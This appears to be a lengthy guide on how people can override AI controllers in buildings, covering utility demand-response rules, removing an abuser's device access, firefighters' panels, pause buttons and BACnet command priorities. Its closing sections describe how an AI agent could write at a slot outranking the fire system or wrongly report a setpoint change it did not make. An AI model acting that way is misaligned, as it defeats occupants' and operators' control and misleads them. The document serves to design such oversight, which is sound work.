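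### The utility

An electricity company may need a building to use less power just when its occupants want more. Britain and Germany differ on whether the customer can refuse.

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (UK Government, 2021) apply to most new home and workplace car chargers in Britain. Owners must be able to override demand response, which means changes to charging made mainly to benefit the electricity system. They must also be able to cancel the random delay of up to ten minutes before charging starts or changes speed. The charger must block an override that could endanger someone, and it must still work if it loses its network connection.

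Buyers may still be enrolled in a scheme they did not seek out. The manufacturer myenergi tells customers in *Smart charge point regulations explained* that it will enrol their chargers in demand response, notify them before each event and let them opt out of it. The regulations guarantee the override to the charger's owner, who at a workplace is typically the employer, but not to an employee or lodger who only plugs in a car.

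Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), issued rules under section 14a of the Energy Industry Act that let local network operators reduce power to certain devices when the network is at risk of overload. *Netzorientierte Steuerung ermöglicht den weiteren Zubau von Wärmepumpen und Ladestationen*, a guide from the German Energy Agency (dena, 2024), explains that participation is compulsory for most heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioners and batteries that were installed since the start of 2024 and can draw more than 4.2 kW. Older devices with no load-control agreement are exempt.

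A German household cannot veto a cut, but the operator cannot switch a device off completely. It must leave at least 4.2 kW, or 40% of the connected power for heat pumps and air conditioners above 11 kW. The household can also manage the cut itself. In dena's provisional formula, the guaranteed minimum for n devices sharing an energy management system is

P = 4.2 + (n − 1) × g × 4.2 kW,

where g is 0.8 for two devices and falls as the number rises.

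If the network operator directly controls a household's 5.3 kW heat pump and 11 kW car charger, it can cut each to 4.2 kW, leaving 8.4 kW in total. If the household manages the cut itself, it is guaranteed only 7.56 kW, but it can run the heat pump at full power and charge the car with the remaining 2.26 kW, plus anything its solar panels produce. Letting the operator set the limit and the occupants decide how to meet it is a good model for other buildings, because the operator knows how much the network can carry and the occupants know their own needs, such as keeping a baby's room warm.

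Network operators must treat affected customers in the same area equally, document each cut and publish details. In return, customers pay lower network charges, with a standard discount of €110 to €190 a year. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Proceedings over failure to implement network tariff reductions for electric vehicles* (2026), the regulator threatened two operators with fines in May 2026 for failing to implement these reductions and gave them until 30 September to comply. Many of the complaints behind its investigation concerned tariffs that vary by time of day.

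California's rules on flexible appliances rely on customer consent, and the first ones cover swimming pool controls. The California Energy Commission (2023) adopted these standards, which took effect in September 2025, and the California Code of Regulations makes remote changes under them depend on the customer's consent. A presentation from the Clean Energy States Alliance (2024) placed low-voltage thermostats in a later phase. Californians who want to know whether they can overrule a utility's change to their thermostat therefore need to check the state building code and the terms of the utility's programme.

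### The former partner

Suppose one adult in the shared house abuses the other, then moves out but keeps the administrator account. The abuser can still turn off the heating, unlock the front door and watch the cameras remotely. Each command carries out the wishes of a human who understands the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the tracking condition concerns relevant moral reasons, and that an abuser's reasons should not count. But the software cannot determine whose reasons should count, so somebody has to remove the abuser's account.

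The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) gives survivors of abuse a way to have a person's access to a device cut off. The governor approved it in October 2025, and Local News Matters gives its starting date as 1 January. A survivor, or someone acting for them, sends a request to the company that manages the account. The request must identify the device and the person to exclude, and include evidence of the abuse, such as a protective order, a police report or a signed statement from a social worker. It must also include proof that the survivor has exclusive legal possession or control of the device. The law does not require a criminal conviction.

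Within two business days, the company must either end the other person's access or explain how to reset the device without a password. It cannot charge a fee, ask other account holders for approval or notify the person it removes. Courts can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each device, including on a perpetrator who keeps accessing a device after their access has ended. The deadline is the same as in the federal Safe Connections Act of 2022, which requires phone companies to separate a survivor's line from an abuser's within two business days, according to the California State Assembly.

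The law leaves some survivors without quick help. Someone who still lives with the abuser may be unable to prove exclusive control. A request made on a Friday may not take effect until Tuesday, and the abuser may still be able to unlock the door until then. The law also excludes devices more than ten years old and those the company no longer supports.

Survivors may also have to contact many companies. Amazon's *California Device Protection Request* directs people to its customer support page, but that covers only Amazon. In the shared house, the survivor might need to contact the hub's vendor and as many as ten device makers, though the inventory would show which ones.

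A reset that needs only physical access is faster, but an abuser who still lives in the home could use it too. It may also erase records that the survivor wants to keep as evidence. Even if the company doesn't alert the abuser, the abuser may notice the loss of access. A survivor who can safely talk to a domestic abuse adviser should do so before making the change.

### The fire service

Firefighters have the strongest claim to overrule everyone else, but they have no user account, may never have seen the building before, and have the least time to learn how to use the controls. They may need to stop a fan that is spreading smoke and keep another running that is clearing it.

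So other people have to understand the system in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system, and therefore on the engineers and inspectors who worked on it. If those people neglected their duties, they may be responsible for an accident. A building's designers and operator owe similar duties to the fire service. Firefighters should be able to give commands without logging in, usually from a dedicated panel, and neither the AI nor anyone else in the building should be able to reverse those commands until the fire service hands control back.

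### When too many people can say no

Letting all these people overrule the AI can cause problems. One office worker may heat a room while a neighbour cools the one next door. People may leave the heating on in empty rooms, or turn off something that others depend on for their safety. Mushkani also warns of "strategic overrides", in which people use the power to overrule for purposes it wasn't meant for.

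Limiting each override to one room, a set range and a fixed time can prevent much of this. Suppose each of the office's 20 rooms can have one two-hour override between 10 pm and 7 am. Even if people use every one, the heating stays up for 40 of the night's 180 room-hours, or 22%. A limited range keeps anyone from setting a room to 10 or 30 °C. The British charger rules show that a device can refuse an unsafe override while allowing the rest.

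These limits work less well for equipment that everyone shares. Two people can each stay within their own room's limits and still send conflicting requests to the same air handler. A boiler, an air handler or a front door needs one named person who can settle disputes, with a deputy for when that person is away. The case for limited overrides is stronger in individual rooms, because people who can't override the AI there may disable the whole system.

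### Who may overrule what

The two example buildings could divide authority as follows. The temperatures and times are illustrative, and local law may change the utility's powers.

| Building | Who | What they may overrule | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office floor | Occupant | Temperature and lighting in the room they are using | 20–24 °C, for two hours |
| Office floor | Night worker | The overnight setting in a room set aside for late work | 20–22 °C, for two hours, renewable while someone is there |
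| Office floor | Operator | Any AI command; may also pause the AI or revoke its access | Records a reason; cannot bypass safety interlocks |
| Office floor | Building manager | The timetable and the ranges open to occupants | Cannot cancel an occupant's override without telling them |
| Shared house | Lodger | Heating, lights and blinds in the lodger's bedroom; may also pause the outside agent | 16–22 °C; cannot connect a new agent |
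| Shared house | Child | Lights and blinds in the child's bedroom | No control of locks, oven or smart plugs |
| Shared house | Either adult | Any AI command; may also revoke an agent's access | Leaves the lodger's bedroom to the lodger, within the agreed range |
| Shared house | Anyone who has moved out | Nothing | The household removes their access that day, or on a date chosen with an adviser if there has been abuse |
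| Both | Utility | Total power used by equipment that a law or contract covers | Leaves a guaranteed minimum; occupants choose what to cut |
| Both | Fire service | Everything, including other people's commands | Until it hands the building back |

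## Placing the switches, panels and software controls

The lodger's right to turn up the bedroom heating is of little use if the only control is an app on someone else's phone. Every power to overrule the AI needs a control point, a place in the building or in software where a person can use that power. Building and product codes, which required manual controls long before language models were connected to thermostats, are a good guide to where such controls belong.

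### The firefighters' panel

The strictest rules apply to buildings with mechanical smoke control, which uses fans and dampers to hold smoke back or clear it. The International Code Council's *Chapter 9 Fire Protection and Life Safety Systems* is part of the 2018 International Building Code, a model code that US states and cities can adopt. The chapter gives the firefighters' panel priority over every other control point in the building. Once a firefighter turns a fan on or off there, no person or program elsewhere may contradict the command.

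*Fire-fighter's smoke control panel*, in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, specifies a panel with a switch marked ON-AUTO-OFF for each smoke-control fan that other systems can also command, and one marked OPEN-AUTO-CLOSE for each such damper. Other controls can operate the equipment only when its switch is set to AUTO, so a firefighter can tell from the switch which command is in force. Lamps are white for normal, red for off or closed, green for on or open, and amber for a fault. The panel goes in the fire command centre in a high-rise and beside the fire alarm panel in most other buildings.

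The building code also requires the panel to act as fast as any other control point. Testers must check that the panel's commands override the rest of the system, and the fire department must be trained to use it before the building can open.

The panel can even overrule some devices that protect equipment, such as the freezestat, which stops a fan before cold air can freeze a coil. The code's only stated exception is for power disconnects. An equipment maker's *VM-1 Smoke Management Application Guide* also lets the panel overrule freezestats, but says it should not bypass overload protection or the switches that stop a fan when duct pressure gets too high. A designer should settle with the local fire authority exactly which devices the panel can overrule.

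NFPA 92 is the National Fire Protection Association's (NFPA) smoke-control standard. Its predecessor, NFPA 92A, required manual commands from the firefighters' station to take precedence over automatic control, according to *System Design Parameters*, part of a fire-panel manual. In its revisions to NFPA 92, NFPA (2023) requires smoke-control systems to be listed to UL 864, a product standard that includes tests of how equipment prioritises signals. An AI vendor's assurance that firefighters' commands will override its software does not replace that listing.

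A large panel can be hard to use. *Firefighter Smoke Control Station*, from the same manual, warns that a building could need hundreds of switches and suggests one for each smoke zone. On the office floor, one switch could control the air handler and its 20 dampers together. Sacramento's *Fan override controls* also requires that firefighters be able to move a switch out of automatic and back without resetting any of the life safety system.

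Many buildings have no mechanical smoke control, so they don't have this panel. The office floor may have only a fire alarm that shuts down the air handler. The AI still must not be able to restart the air handler.

### Hand, off and auto

Building engineers routinely use a similar switch, called a hand-off-auto switch, which sits on or near a motor's starter, usually in the plant room. In "hand", the motor runs regardless of what the automation commands. In "off", it stays stopped, and in "auto", it follows the automation. The switch is normally wired into the motor's control circuit, so it works even if the software has crashed.

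Engineers fit these switches largely by custom, so they can run a fan during testing or keep it going when a controller fails. Some controllers provide similar manual control in software. Beckhoff's *Priority controller* ranks a command at the control cabinet above one from the operator's screen, and both above the automatic program.

A hand-off-auto switch can stop an AI, but it also stops the ordinary automatic control. If the operator turns the office's supply fan to hand, neither the optimiser nor the control loop that matches fan speed to duct pressure affects it. To keep the ordinary controls running without the AI, the operator needs a separate switch on the gateway, the computer that relays the optimiser's commands, with positions such as "AI" and "timetable".

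People also forget to turn the switch back, and a fan left in hand mode can run all night. The VM-1 guide says a firefighters' panel need not bypass the hand switches on shared fans if those switches are in plant rooms, out of the public's reach, and send a trouble signal to the main control centre when someone uses them. The same signal would be useful on any fan with a hand switch.

Setting the switch to "off" stops the motor but may leave parts of the circuit live, so anyone working inside the fan needs to use the isolating switch. Setting it to "hand" could keep the fan blowing smoke around the building. Informal but sensible advice on an engineers' forum, *Fire Alarm Shutdown*, is that these switches should never bypass a fire alarm shutdown unless they belong to an approved smoke-control system.

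### Ovens and garage doors

Appliance rules put the main control on the appliance. *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), an amendment to safety standard 60335-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers commands that people can give out of sight of an appliance, including by sound. Before an oven can run this way, someone must set a control on the oven to remote operation and set how long the oven will run. The oven must show that it is in remote mode and have a stop switch that is easy to see and reach. Its own controls take priority over remote ones.

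An agent in the shared house could therefore start such an oven only after somebody had prepared it by hand, and anyone in the kitchen could stop it. This is sensible because a person in the kitchen can see if somebody has left a plastic tray inside.

The exemptions cover much of what ambient AI controls. An appliance that can run remotely without creating a hazard needs neither the stop switch nor the manual setting. The standard's examples include fans, air conditioners, water heaters and motors for windows, doors and shutters. The priority rule still applies to these appliances, but only to the controls they have. Under these clauses, a fan could comply without any buttons. The sixth edition (IEC, 2020) adds requirements on unauthorised access and on transmission failures over public networks, but a buyer should still check that a device has a manual control.

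Garage doors have stricter rules because a moving door can hurt someone the phone user cannot see. The US federal rule *Unattended operation requirements* lets a system close a door unattended only after someone deliberately enables that function. A sound and a flashing light must run for at least five seconds before the door moves. Pressing any wall control, remote or keypad during the warning cancels the movement, and pressing one while the door is moving stops it.

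If a safety device stops and reverses the closing door, the system may try once more. If the second attempt also fails, the system must wait until somebody uses an ordinary door control. Another request from the phone or program that sent the first one doesn't count, so an agent could not keep trying to close a door blocked by a bicycle.

An add-on controller must not interfere with a motorised door's normal operation or its protection against trapping people. But DASMA (2020), a door manufacturers' association, warns that not all third-party devices and apps are certified. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the product standard for door openers, UL 325, requires the most common ones to have a release handle so that people can disconnect the motor and move the door by hand in a power cut.

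The garage-door rules are a better model for AI-controlled motors than the appliance exemptions, because they require a warning where the movement will happen and let people stop it with any control they already use.

### Emergency stops

*Safety of machinery* (2015), standard 13850 from the International Organization for Standardization, sets the rules for emergency stops. The stop must be available at all times, and a single human action must trigger it. People must be able to press it without first thinking through the consequences. It overrides the machine's other functions without impairing protective ones, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

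IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide, quotes the standard's clauses on placing emergency stops. The actuator should be red, on a yellow background where practicable, without any words. It should be 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor and directly accessible to anyone who may need it, for example at entrances and exits. Designers should try to prevent accidental presses through good placement before adding a guard. If a wireless handset has an emergency stop, at least one other must always be available on the machine.

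The handset rule works well for phones. An app can be a convenient extra control point, but the building also needs a fixed one in case the phone is lost, flat or with someone else.

The emergency-stop standard excludes machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it was not written for cloud software. An "AI off" button shouldn't be red on a yellow plate, because somebody whose sleeve has caught in a fan belt may press any button with those colours, and pausing the optimiser will not stop the fan.

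### Six places for a control point

The times below are rough estimates, and none includes the time it takes to get there.

| Place | What a person can stop there | How fast | Who can reach it | Without the network? | Without the AI's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | That device | At once | Anyone beside it, but not if it is above a ceiling | Yes | Yes |
| Room wall | The AI's settings for one room | Lights at once; temperature over many minutes | Anyone in the room | Yes, if wired to the light or field controller | Yes, if the AI cannot simply change the setting back |
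| Plant room | A fan, pump or boiler that serves many rooms | Seconds | Operator and engineers | Yes | Yes |
| Hub or gateway | Every AI command that passes through it | Seconds, but earlier settings remain | Whoever can reach the box or a button connected to it | Yes, without the internet | Yes, if the gateway itself rejects the commands |
| App | One device, one AI or the whole home, depending on the app | Seconds to a minute | People with an account and a working phone | Often not | Only if the app commands the hub or device directly |
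| Vendor's cloud | The AI's decisions or its access | Seconds to several minutes | Account holders and the vendor's staff | No | Yes, if a separate access system enforces the stop |

Wall controls are the most useful of these for occupants, but also the easiest to misjudge, because panels that look identical can work differently. Some connect directly to the field controller, while others send a request to a supervisory controller or a cloud service. An installer can tell them apart by disconnecting the network and pressing the button.

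A conventional light switch that cuts power to a smart bulb will always turn it off, but nobody can then turn it on from anywhere else. A wireless switch leaves the bulb powered, but may stop working if the hub fails.

Two stop controls on the same phone can also differ in whether they depend on the outside agent. If an adult types "stop" to the agent, it has to understand the message and act on it. If the adult presses a pause button in the hub's app, the hub can reject the agent's commands whatever the agent does. The pause button is a much better stop control, though it may still need the internet if the app reaches the hub through the vendor's cloud.

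An operator's distance from a switch can matter more than how fast the switch acts. A plant-room switch that acts within a second is slower overall than an app's pause button that takes a minute to work if the plant room is five minutes away and the operator has to find the key.

### Saying "stop"

A spoken command saves people from crossing the room, and for someone with limited mobility it may be the only quick control. But the system has to distinguish a real command from a line on television. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scenes that two researchers acted out in a home. In 17 video clips, the system had to decide whether to act. The right decision was to do nothing in 13 clips, and either to do nothing or to ask in one. Of the other three, one showed a real fall and two showed commands clearly addressed to the system.

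Idealised versions of simple detectors, such as one that listens for a wake word and one that recognises body positions, would have acted in all 17 cases. They would have been right about the three real events and wrong about the other 14. The researchers recorded what an idealised detector would do with each clip instead of running real detectors, which would miss some events.

They ran nine set-ups built on language models that can process images or sound, and all nine missed the fall. One set-up, in which a model judged between two other models' decisions, carried out one of the two genuine commands, while the other eight carried out neither.

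The models were not always safe when they did act. According to the paper's summary, each acted wrongly in at most one of the 14 cases, but its detailed figures show that a set-up using speech transcripts did so in four. A set-up that processed the audio directly mostly asked the user what to do, but changed its decision in 16 of the 17 cases when the researchers repeated the test. The most accurate set-up was right 82% of the time because it always refused to act.

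Three genuine events are too few to measure reliability. Even if they had been a random sample of events at home, a system that handled 63% of such events correctly would fail all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The researchers scripted the scenes and ran most of the tests only once. They also used fairly small models, and larger ones may do better.

None of the clips contained a spoken "stop", so the experiment did not measure how often one would fail. A fixed phrase should be easier to recognise than a fall, and in most rooms wrongly pausing the AI does less harm than wrongly acting. Still, the results are a reason not to make a spoken stop depend on a language model's judgement of what the speaker meant.

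Speed is another reason. The vision model took between 4.9 and 8.6 seconds to decide, depending on how much video it processed, while the minimum warning for a garage door lasts five seconds. The model also needed about 60 GB of graphics memory, so most homes would have to run it in the cloud, and the voice control would stop working if the internet connection failed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using a sensitive detector to notice possible falls and a language model to filter out false alarms. Choosing the better of the detectors and the vision model in every case would have given 16 correct decisions out of 17, but the researchers did not build a system that could make that choice.

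A simple detector on the hub could listen for one fixed phrase and pause the AI without going through it. If the phrase in a film set it off, the heating would continue on its timetable. The phrase shouldn't unlock doors or stop ventilation. There should always be a physical control that also pauses the AI, because some people cannot speak and alarms can drown out speech.

### One button for the whole building

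A single "AI off" button is attractive when a fault affects many rooms. A faulty optimiser could raise all 20 office setpoints to 27 °C in one cycle. If correcting each room at the wall took half a minute, all 20 would take ten minutes, and the next cycle could undo the work five minutes later. With one button, somebody could pause the optimiser in the time it takes to walk across the floor.

It would also be clearer, because most people on the floor won't know that a cloud optimiser exists, let alone who has its login. ISO likewise says that a machine's emergency stop should normally cover the whole machine.

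The standard allows smaller areas of control, though, where stopping all linked machinery could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. A building-wide button affects people who were comfortable. A visitor may mistake it for the door release, or someone may press it out of malice. Worse, someone may press it when they need to stop the equipment itself.

These objections would be decisive if the button cut power to the controllers, but they are much weaker if it only makes the gateway ignore the optimiser, because the floor then returns to its timetable. If the optimiser saves 15% of the floor's energy, close to what Amazon reported for its grocery sites, an accidental press that stopped it for one working day in 250 would waste about 0.06% of a year's energy.

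The office should therefore have such a button, as long as the floor can run safely without the AI and the room controls keep working after someone presses it.

Anyone should be able to use the button to stop the AI, but only the operator should be able to restart it, after finding out why somebody stopped it. The earlier division of authority let only the operator pause the AI. Occupants should have that power too, because the night worker may be the only person there at 11 pm.

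### The layout for the office floor

| Control point | Location | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 room controls | Beside each room's door | "This room: warmer / cooler. Lasts 2 hours." | Changes one room within the agreed range |
| AI pause button | Near the main exit, well away from the door release | "Pause AI on this floor. Fans and heating keep running." | The gateway rejects the optimiser's commands until the operator resets it |
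| Operator's screen | Building office, with a remote login | "AI: running / paused / access removed" | Overrules single commands, pauses or restarts the AI, or revokes its access |
| Hand-off-auto switch | Plant room, beside the air handler | "Supply fan: hand / off / auto" | Runs or stops the fan, whatever the automation commands |
| Isolating switch | Beside the fan | "Cuts power to supply fan" | Makes the fan safe to work on, once someone has locked the switch off |
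| Firefighters' panel, if the code requires one | Beside the fire alarm panel | "Supply fan: ON / AUTO / OFF" | Overrides all other control points |

Emergency stops don't need a label because people recognise a red button on a yellow background. No sign for pausing an AI is as familiar, so an AI pause button needs a short label in the languages that people on the floor read. A blue or white button would be harder to confuse with an emergency stop.

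The top of the 0.6 to 1.7 metre range is too high for many wheelchair users. A height of about 1.1 metres, with clear floor space in front, suits more people. The button should need only a light push, without gripping or twisting, and raised lettering would help people who cannot see the label. A lamp and a short tone can confirm that the AI has paused. The lamp should not rely on red and green alone, because many colour-blind people confuse them.

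A guest in the meeting room can use the wall control and the pause button without an account. The installer can add a code that opens a web page with more options, but a guest with no phone must still be able to cool the room. Guests do not need access to the gateway, so it can stay in a locked cupboard with only its button outside.

### The layout for the shared house

All 26 devices with actuators need a control that works by hand, and the four sensors need a way to stop them watching.

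| Devices | Control without an app |
|---|---|
| 11 room lights and 1 stair light | Wall switches, with one at each end of the stairs |
| Thermostat and 3 radiator valves | Buttons on the thermostat and a knob on each valve |
| 4 blinds | A button or cord beside each window |
| 3 smart plugs | A button on each plug |
| Oven | Its own dial and stop switch |
| 2 door locks | A key outside and a knob that turns the bolt inside |
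| 2 cameras and 2 motion sensors | A lens cover on each camera; a removable battery or plug for each motion sensor |
| Vendor's assistant and outside agent | One pause button in the hall |

The label on the hall button could read "Pause AI. Lights, heating and locks still work by hand." A wired button, or one that reaches the hub directly by radio, would work without the internet. Anyone could press it, including the child, and either adult could restart the AI.

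The household needs to check what the button covers. It may not stop an agent connected to a device maker's own service, or automations the agent has already written. Some hubs may be able to pause an outside agent but not their built-in assistant, in which case the button's label should name only the agent.

One test of the layout is whether a babysitter can turn on the stair light, warm the child's bedroom, cover a camera and stop the AI from closing the blinds, all without a password or a phone call. The inside knob must still open the front door if the power fails.

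## Making a person's command outrank the AI's

A control point is useful only if the equipment carries out the commands of the person using it. Several people and programs can send a setpoint for the office's meeting room, but the field controller can follow only one at a time. In many commercial buildings, a protocol called BACnet determines which one.

### How BACnet ranks commands

BACnet, a standard maintained by the American engineering society ASHRAE, lets building equipment from different manufacturers exchange readings and commands. For a value that several people and programs may command, such as a fan's speed, the controller keeps 16 slots for commands, ranked from 1 (highest) to 16 (lowest).

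Under the rules quoted in an official interpretation from ASHRAE (2025), each command goes into the slot its sender specifies, or into slot 16 if the sender specifies none. The controller continuously checks the slots and uses the value in the highest-ranking one that isn't empty. A command stays in its slot until someone replaces it or clears it by writing an empty value, Null, to the same slot. If all 16 slots are empty, the controller uses a stored default, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains.

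Beckhoff's page gives five of the slots a specific purpose. Slot 1 is for life-safety commands from a person, and slot 2 is for automatic ones, such as starting smoke extraction. Slot 5 protects critical equipment, for example from frost. Slot 6 enforces minimum on and off times, and slot 8 is for the operator's commands.

Manufacturers use the other 11 slots differently. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) reserves slot 15 for schedules. Siemens has more than one scheme. Its *Blocks* leaves slots 9 to 13 unused, but its *Lighting Control* puts room switches at 13. If two programs share a slot, the later command replaces the earlier one, and either program can clear the slot for both. Chipkin's *BACnet* therefore advises giving each function its own slot.

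Some values have no priority slots. According to Software Toolbox, physical outputs always have them, but stored values, which many controllers use for setpoints, have them only if the manufacturer included them. Without slots, each new command overwrites the previous one, and the controller ignores any slot number in the command. Under the rules that ASHRAE quotes, the controller can also report that it has cleared a command when nothing has changed. Before relying on priorities, the installer should check that all 20 of the office's setpoints have slots.

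### How an old AI command comes back

Suppose the optimiser writes the meeting room's heating setpoint at slot 10, the operator uses slot 8 and the timetable uses slot 15. The other slots are empty.

| Time | Event | Slot 8: operator | Slot 10: AI | Slot 15: timetable | Setpoint in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Only the timetable is active | Empty | Empty | 21 °C | 21 °C |
| 2:00 pm | The optimiser lowers the heating | Empty | 19 °C | 21 °C | 19 °C |
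| 2:10 pm | The operator overrides it | 22 °C | 19 °C | 21 °C | 22 °C |
| 2:15 pm | The optimiser writes again | 22 °C | 18 °C | 21 °C | 22 °C |
| 2:20 pm | The AI's link fails | 22 °C | 18 °C | 21 °C | 22 °C |
| 5:00 pm | The operator releases slot 8 | Empty | 18 °C | 21 °C | **18 °C** |
| 10:00 pm | The timetable changes to its night setting | Empty | 18 °C | 16 °C | **18 °C** |
| 7:00 am | The timetable changes to its day setting | Empty | 18 °C | 21 °C | **18 °C** |
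| 8:30 am | The operator clears slot 10 | Empty | Empty | 21 °C | 21 °C |

The override works until the operator releases it. The room then follows the 18 °C command that the optimiser wrote almost three hours earlier and can no longer correct. That command also blocks the timetable, so the room is too cold for people working in it and warmer than it needs to be overnight.

The AI pause button near the exit could cause the same problem. If it only makes the gateway reject new commands, the old ones stay in force. To return the floor to its timetable, the gateway must also clear the AI's slot on all 20 setpoints.

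### Clearing the AI's slot

In the example, the operator should have cleared slot 10 before releasing slot 8. This step is easy to miss unless the screen shows what will take over, such as "Release to 18 °C, written by AI at 2:15 pm". BACnet can store the information needed for this. Elipse's *timeValue.commandTimeArray* describes a property that records when each slot last received a command or a release, and another property can record who sent it.

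The release has to specify the right slot. If a program writes at slot 10 but later sends Null without a slot number, BACnet clears slot 16 instead. This may explain a problem a user reported in *volttron actuator agent rpc revert not working*. The user's program wrote to slot 10 through VOLTTRON, an open-source platform for building control software, then ran the command to undo the change, which failed without producing an error.

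VOLTTRON can also block a program from undoing a change. A program can reserve a device for a set time, and according to VOLTTRON's *Actuator Agent*, other programs get an error if they try to reset the device during that time. If the AI has reserved the air handler, a stop button that works through VOLTTRON might fail too, so it needs its own way to clear the slots.

Equipment should be able to clear an old AI command automatically, because nobody may be watching when its link to the AI fails. VOLTTRON can send devices a heartbeat, a signal that alternates between 1 and 0, every 60 seconds by default. When the heartbeat stops, a device should drop VOLTTRON's commands and return to normal operation, but an installer has to make sure it does.

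A heartbeat shows only that the software sending it is running. The gateway could keep sending one after losing its connection to the cloud optimiser. A timer in the field controller that restarts with each new AI command would be better. The office's optimiser writes every 15 minutes, so a 35-minute limit would allow for one missed command. In the example, the controller would have cleared slot 10 at 2:50 pm, and the room would have gone to 21 °C when the operator released the override.

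Restarting the controller may also clear the old command, since Software Toolbox's guide says a restart empties every slot. But that would remove the operator's override too, and a working optimiser would refill its own slot within 15 minutes.

### Overrides that nobody releases

People also leave old commands in place. A Schneider Electric support article describes an operator who turned off a piece of equipment that a program at slot 10 was commanding to run. The equipment stayed off because nobody had released the operator's command, which outranked the program's.

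Forgotten overrides accumulate. Suppose the office's operator overrides one room a week, chosen at random, and forgets to release one override in ten. After four years, about 21 forgotten overrides would be spread over roughly 13 of the 20 rooms, and neither the AI nor the timetable could control the heating in those rooms.

Schneider Electric's article recommends setting the operator's workstation to slot 10 as well, so that programs can take back control. This would be a bad choice for a building with an AI optimiser, because the operator and the optimiser would share a slot and the optimiser's next command would cancel the operator's within 15 minutes.

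It is safer to keep the operator at a higher-ranking slot and give every override an end time. BACnet's ranking rules do not set an end time, so a controller in the building has to run a timer and clear the slot when it runs out. A phone or web page is a poor place for the timer, because the override would become permanent if the phone's battery died.

An operator's override may need to last longer than the two hours occupants get. A reasonable default is for it to expire at the end of the working day, with the option to choose another time. If the operator keeps renewing the same override because the AI is making bad decisions, it would be better to pause the AI.

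### When a wall switch does nothing

In Siemens' lighting scheme, the AI's command can override a person's even when everything works as designed. Wall switches, presence detectors and schedules all normally write at slot 13, where the most recent command applies. An operator at the management screen can write at slot 13 for a temporary override or at slot 8 for one that lasts until someone releases it.

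If an AI writes "off" at slot 10, neither the wall switch nor the presence detector can turn the lights on, so somebody could walk into a dark room and be unable to light it. Siemens' controllers also reject the switch's command instead of storing it, so the lights will not come on later when the AI clears its slot.

The software may report success even when a command has no effect. ASHRAE (2024) added a command to BACnet that toggles a light on or off. If the command comes from a slot that ranks too low, the controller must treat it as successful but leave all the slots unchanged.

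*Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (Verush, 2026) describes a similar result with an ordinary command on a test rack at a security event in Thun, Switzerland. Slot 2 was holding one room's lighting at 100%. Verush wrote 50% at slot 8 and received the reply "Property was updated", although slot 8 cannot outrank slot 2. A wall panel or app should therefore check which value and slot are in force before telling someone that their command worked.

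The AI should rank below people and above the timetable. In Siemens' scheme, moving the AI to another slot does not achieve this by itself, because the wall switches and the timetable share slot 13. The AI outranks both at slot 10 and neither at slot 14. At slot 13, its next command cancels whatever a person chose at the switch.

The installer can fix this by moving the timetable to slot 15 and putting the AI at 14. The switches and presence detectors can stay at 13, as long as a timer clears their commands. Without the timer, the first person to press a switch would override the AI permanently.

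### When a stop has to wait

Many motors wear out faster if they start and stop repeatedly, so BACnet controllers can enforce minimum on and off times. While the timer runs, slot 6 holds the equipment in its current state and overrides the operator's command at slot 8.

Suppose an extract fan has a minimum running time of ten minutes. A program starts it at 2:00 pm, and the operator tells it to stop at 2:02 pm. The wait is

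wait = max(0, minimum running time − time already run) = 10 − 2 = 8 minutes.

An operator who doesn't know about slot 6 may think the AI is refusing to stop. A fan that has been running for hours may also not stop immediately, because Siemens' controllers can apply a separate switch-off delay that starts when the stop command arrives.

Siemens says commands at slots 1 to 5 take effect at once, regardless of these timers, which is consistent with BACnet's ranking. But an older manual from WAGO, another controller manufacturer, gives an example in which sun blinds have to stay down for at least ten minutes, even if a command at slot 2 tells them to move. Testing a particular controller is the only way to be sure what it does.

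Moving the operator's stop to slot 1 might avoid the wait, but it would then outrank automatic smoke extraction at slot 2. In an emergency, the operator should use the fan's isolating switch, which does not depend on the slots.

### Setting the AI's rank and limits

The office floor could use the following arrangement.

| Slot | Who or what uses it | When the command ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Fire and smoke controls | When the fire service or fire system releases it |
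| 5 | Frost protection | When the danger has passed |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times | When the timer runs out |
| 8 | Operator | At the end of the day, or a time the operator chooses |
| 13 | Room controls | After two hours |
| 14 | AI | After 35 minutes without a new command |
| 15 | Timetable | When the next timetable entry replaces it |
| None | Stored default | Applies whenever all slots are empty |

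The AI must also be unable to use a higher-ranking slot. VOLTTRON's *BACnet Driver* has a setting that rejects any command ranked above a chosen slot. The default is slot 8, which would let an AI write at the operator's level, so the installer should change it to 14 on this floor.

Language-model agents need this limit even more, because some can choose their own slot. Glama's *write_setpoint* lists a tool that lets agents change building setpoints through MCP. Agents can optionally set a priority from 1 to 16, but the listing gives no guidance on which to use. An agent that chose slot 1 could outrank the fire system. Another MCP tool, published on the Python software index PyPI, gives example commands that name no slot. If such a command went into slot 16, the timetable at 15 would outrank it, and the agent might wrongly report that it had changed the temperature.

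The limit belongs in the gateway or another device that the AI cannot reconfigure, not just in the AI's instructions.

A slot number also doesn't prove who sent a command. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* says that each user's privileges determine which slots they can command from the company's management platform. But Inductive Automation's *system.bacnet.writeWithPriority* describes a function that lets a script choose its own priority, with no client permission restrictions. A command at slot 8 may therefore come from a program rather than the operator, especially since many building networks do not authenticate senders.

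Ranking cannot tell a sensible value from a dangerous one, either. If the optimiser writes 5 °C and no higher-ranking slot is filled, BACnet will select 5 °C. The field controller should therefore apply fixed limits after it has chosen a command:

setpoint used = min(max(command, lowest allowed), highest allowed).

Limits of 20 and 24 °C during working hours would have changed the old 18 °C command in the example to 20 °C. The operator would still have had to clear the command, but the room would have been more comfortable until then. The controller should also raise an alarm when it corrects a command, because otherwise the limits could hide a faulty optimiser for months.

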